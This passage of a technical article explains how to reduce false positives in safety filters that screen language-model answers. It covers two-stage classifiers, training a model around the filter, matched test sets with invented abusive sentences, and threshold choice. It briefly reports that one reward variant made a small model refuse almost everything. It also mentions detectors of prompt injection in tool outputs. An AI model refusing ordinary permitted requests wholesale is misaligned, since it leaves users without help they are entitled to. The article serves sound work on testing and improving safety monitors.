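Several judges can also agree on the wrong answer. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a study of hate speech moderation across cultures, three language models all agreed on 143 texts and were wrong on 31 of them. The human annotators were unanimous on 14 of those 31, so those 14 texts weren't especially ambiguous.

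A developer with a good graphics processor may not need two stages. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes small safety classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a larger model. The small ones take about 0.02 seconds per text. The fastest large guard model in the comparison, with 8 billion parameters, takes 0.05, so running it on every answer would add only 0.03 seconds per answer. On answers in one multilingual benchmark, that large model had an F1 of 79, compared with about 49 for the small ones.

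### Training the language model around the filter

A developer who controls the language model's weights can also train it to write answers that the filter judges correctly. The usual method is to reward answers that pass the filter. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this often produces answers that score just below the threshold, where a small error by the filter changes the verdict. They prove that, if higher scores mean more harm and the threshold is set optimally, the model and filter together do worst on answers that score exactly at the threshold.

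Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards answers for being far from the threshold on either side:

reward = u + |t − 0.5|

Here *u* is a helpfulness score from another model, and *t* is the filter's probability that the answer is unsafe. An obviously harmless answer gets a high reward because the filter will pass it. The second term is also high for an obviously harmful answer, because the filter will catch it.

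Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, including ordinary requests, harmful questions and jailbreak attempts, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would see. It gave every blocked answer the lowest possible score for helpfulness, so fewer false positives should raise helpfulness.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
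| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, but helpfulness hardly changed except for the smallest, so this mainly reduces harm. Helpfulness changed little partly because there was little to fix on ordinary requests. Even before training, at least 99% of the answers to them scored below 0.1 or above 0.9.

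The method also can't correct a filter that is confidently wrong, a weakness that Ball and Haupt acknowledge. With toxic-bert as the filter, the sentence about the "stupid essay" would get 0.497 for its distance from the threshold, and the same sentence without "stupid" would get 0.4995. Such a small difference would do almost nothing to steer the model away from the false positive.

Ball and Haupt tested a version that dropped *u* and rewarded only the distance from the threshold. With Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness fell when they used either of two smaller classifiers, from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma-2B and from 3.02 to 2.71 with a Granite Guardian model of 125 million parameters, which is close to toxic-bert's size. Helpfulness rose slightly with Llama Guard 2. The same reward made the smallest language model refuse almost everything.

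Training a model to work around toxic-bert is therefore a poor way to reduce false positives. It also costs far more than adding a second judge, and Ball and Haupt do not settle whether the benefit would remain if the filter changed.

### Building a test set

To test these remedies, a developer needs harmless texts that the filter is likely to flag, each paired with an abusive text that uses similar words. The following pairs are invented.

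| Kind | Harmless text | Matched abusive text |
|---|---|---|
| Identity statement | "My neighbour is deaf and teaches chess." | "My neighbour is deaf and too stupid for chess." |
| Quotation | "The report quotes a landlord who called Roma tenants dirty." | "Roma tenants are dirty." |
| Counterspeech | "Calling refugees parasites is cruel." | "Refugees are parasites." |
| Strong word without a target | "That's a stupid bug, but one line fixes it." | "That's a stupid question, and so are you." |

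Including an abusive text in each pair keeps the developer from mistaking a lenient filter for a good one. Comparing the scores within each pair also shows whether changing the threshold can help. If the abusive text scores higher in nearly every pair, some threshold may separate most of the abusive texts from the harmless ones. If it scores higher in only about half, the classifier can't tell them apart, and the developer needs a different classifier or a second judge.

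The set also needs a large, human-labeled random sample of the application's real answers. Results on other text can be badly misleading. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, showed this for another kind of classifier, which looks for hidden instructions in the data an AI agent receives from its tools. A Protect AI detector of this kind wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. At the 30.1% rate, it would have stopped 69.1% of the agent's tasks, since a single wrong flag stops a task.

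Across the fifteen detectors that Liu tested, false positive rates on ordinary text didn't predict the rates on tool outputs, but rates on one of the two sets of tool outputs did predict how the detectors ranked on the other. Developers should therefore test a filter on the kind of text it will check, such as news summaries for a news summariser or answers about code for a coding assistant.

Formatting can also affect the false positive rate. Removing field names from tool outputs cut another detector's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed how many attacks it caught at its default threshold. Nobody seems to have tried this with toxic-bert, but it is easy to test by scoring an answer with and without its markup.

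#### Choosing the threshold

The developer should choose the threshold on one half of the test set and measure the result on the other. Matched texts have to stay in the same half, or the second half will contain near-copies of texts used to choose the threshold. Paschalides and colleagues had to remove 14.7% of the training texts from a published hate speech dataset, made partly by changing a few words in existing texts, because they were linked to texts held back for testing or validation.

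The best threshold may differ from the default of 0.5. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports the best thresholds for one type of small classifier on several datasets: 0.15 for toxicity, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.68 for a combined set.

Setting a limit on false positives is safer than choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a caller has finished speaking, tried both. The most accurate threshold was 0.24 on one set of recordings and 0.65 on another, because accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds. A threshold chosen for a false positive rate of 10% worked better on new recordings, although the rate rose to 12–14%. A developer who can accept 3% should therefore aim for about 2%.

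Here are invented results for a toxicity filter.

| Threshold | Ordinary answers flagged | Identity statements flagged | Quotations and counterspeech flagged | Abusive texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 45% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 30% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 15% | 52% |

If the developer allows at most 2% false positives on ordinary answers and identity statements, 0.9 is the best of these thresholds, since 0.99 misses far more abuse. But no threshold in the table works for quotations and counterspeech, because even 0.99 flags 15% of them and misses almost half the abuse.

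Whether that matters depends on the application. For a travel assistant with 94% ordinary answers, 5% identity statements and 1% quotations or counterspeech, the overall false positive rate at 0.9 is

0.94 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.8%

The figure is 9.4% for a news summariser with shares of 60%, 10% and 30%. The travel assistant can use the filter as it is, but the summariser should send its flagged answers to a judge.

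#### How many texts are enough

Setting a rough threshold takes few labels. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems and found that ten labeled examples gave most of the possible improvement in F1 over a threshold of 0.5. But maximising F1 can fail when there are few harmless examples. On one benchmark with 123 positive examples and 27 negative ones, the fitted threshold scored an F1 of 0.901, the same as flagging everything.

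Measuring a low error rate takes many more test texts. For *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), annotators checked 200 conversations that a language model had labeled toxic and found that 7 were harmless, or 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 7.1%. A developer with 200 quotations in the test set would face similar uncertainty. Even if the filter flags none of 300 harmless texts, its true false positive rate could be as high as 1%.

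The developer should repeat the test after any change to the language model, its instructions or the filter, because the old threshold may no longer suit the model's answers.
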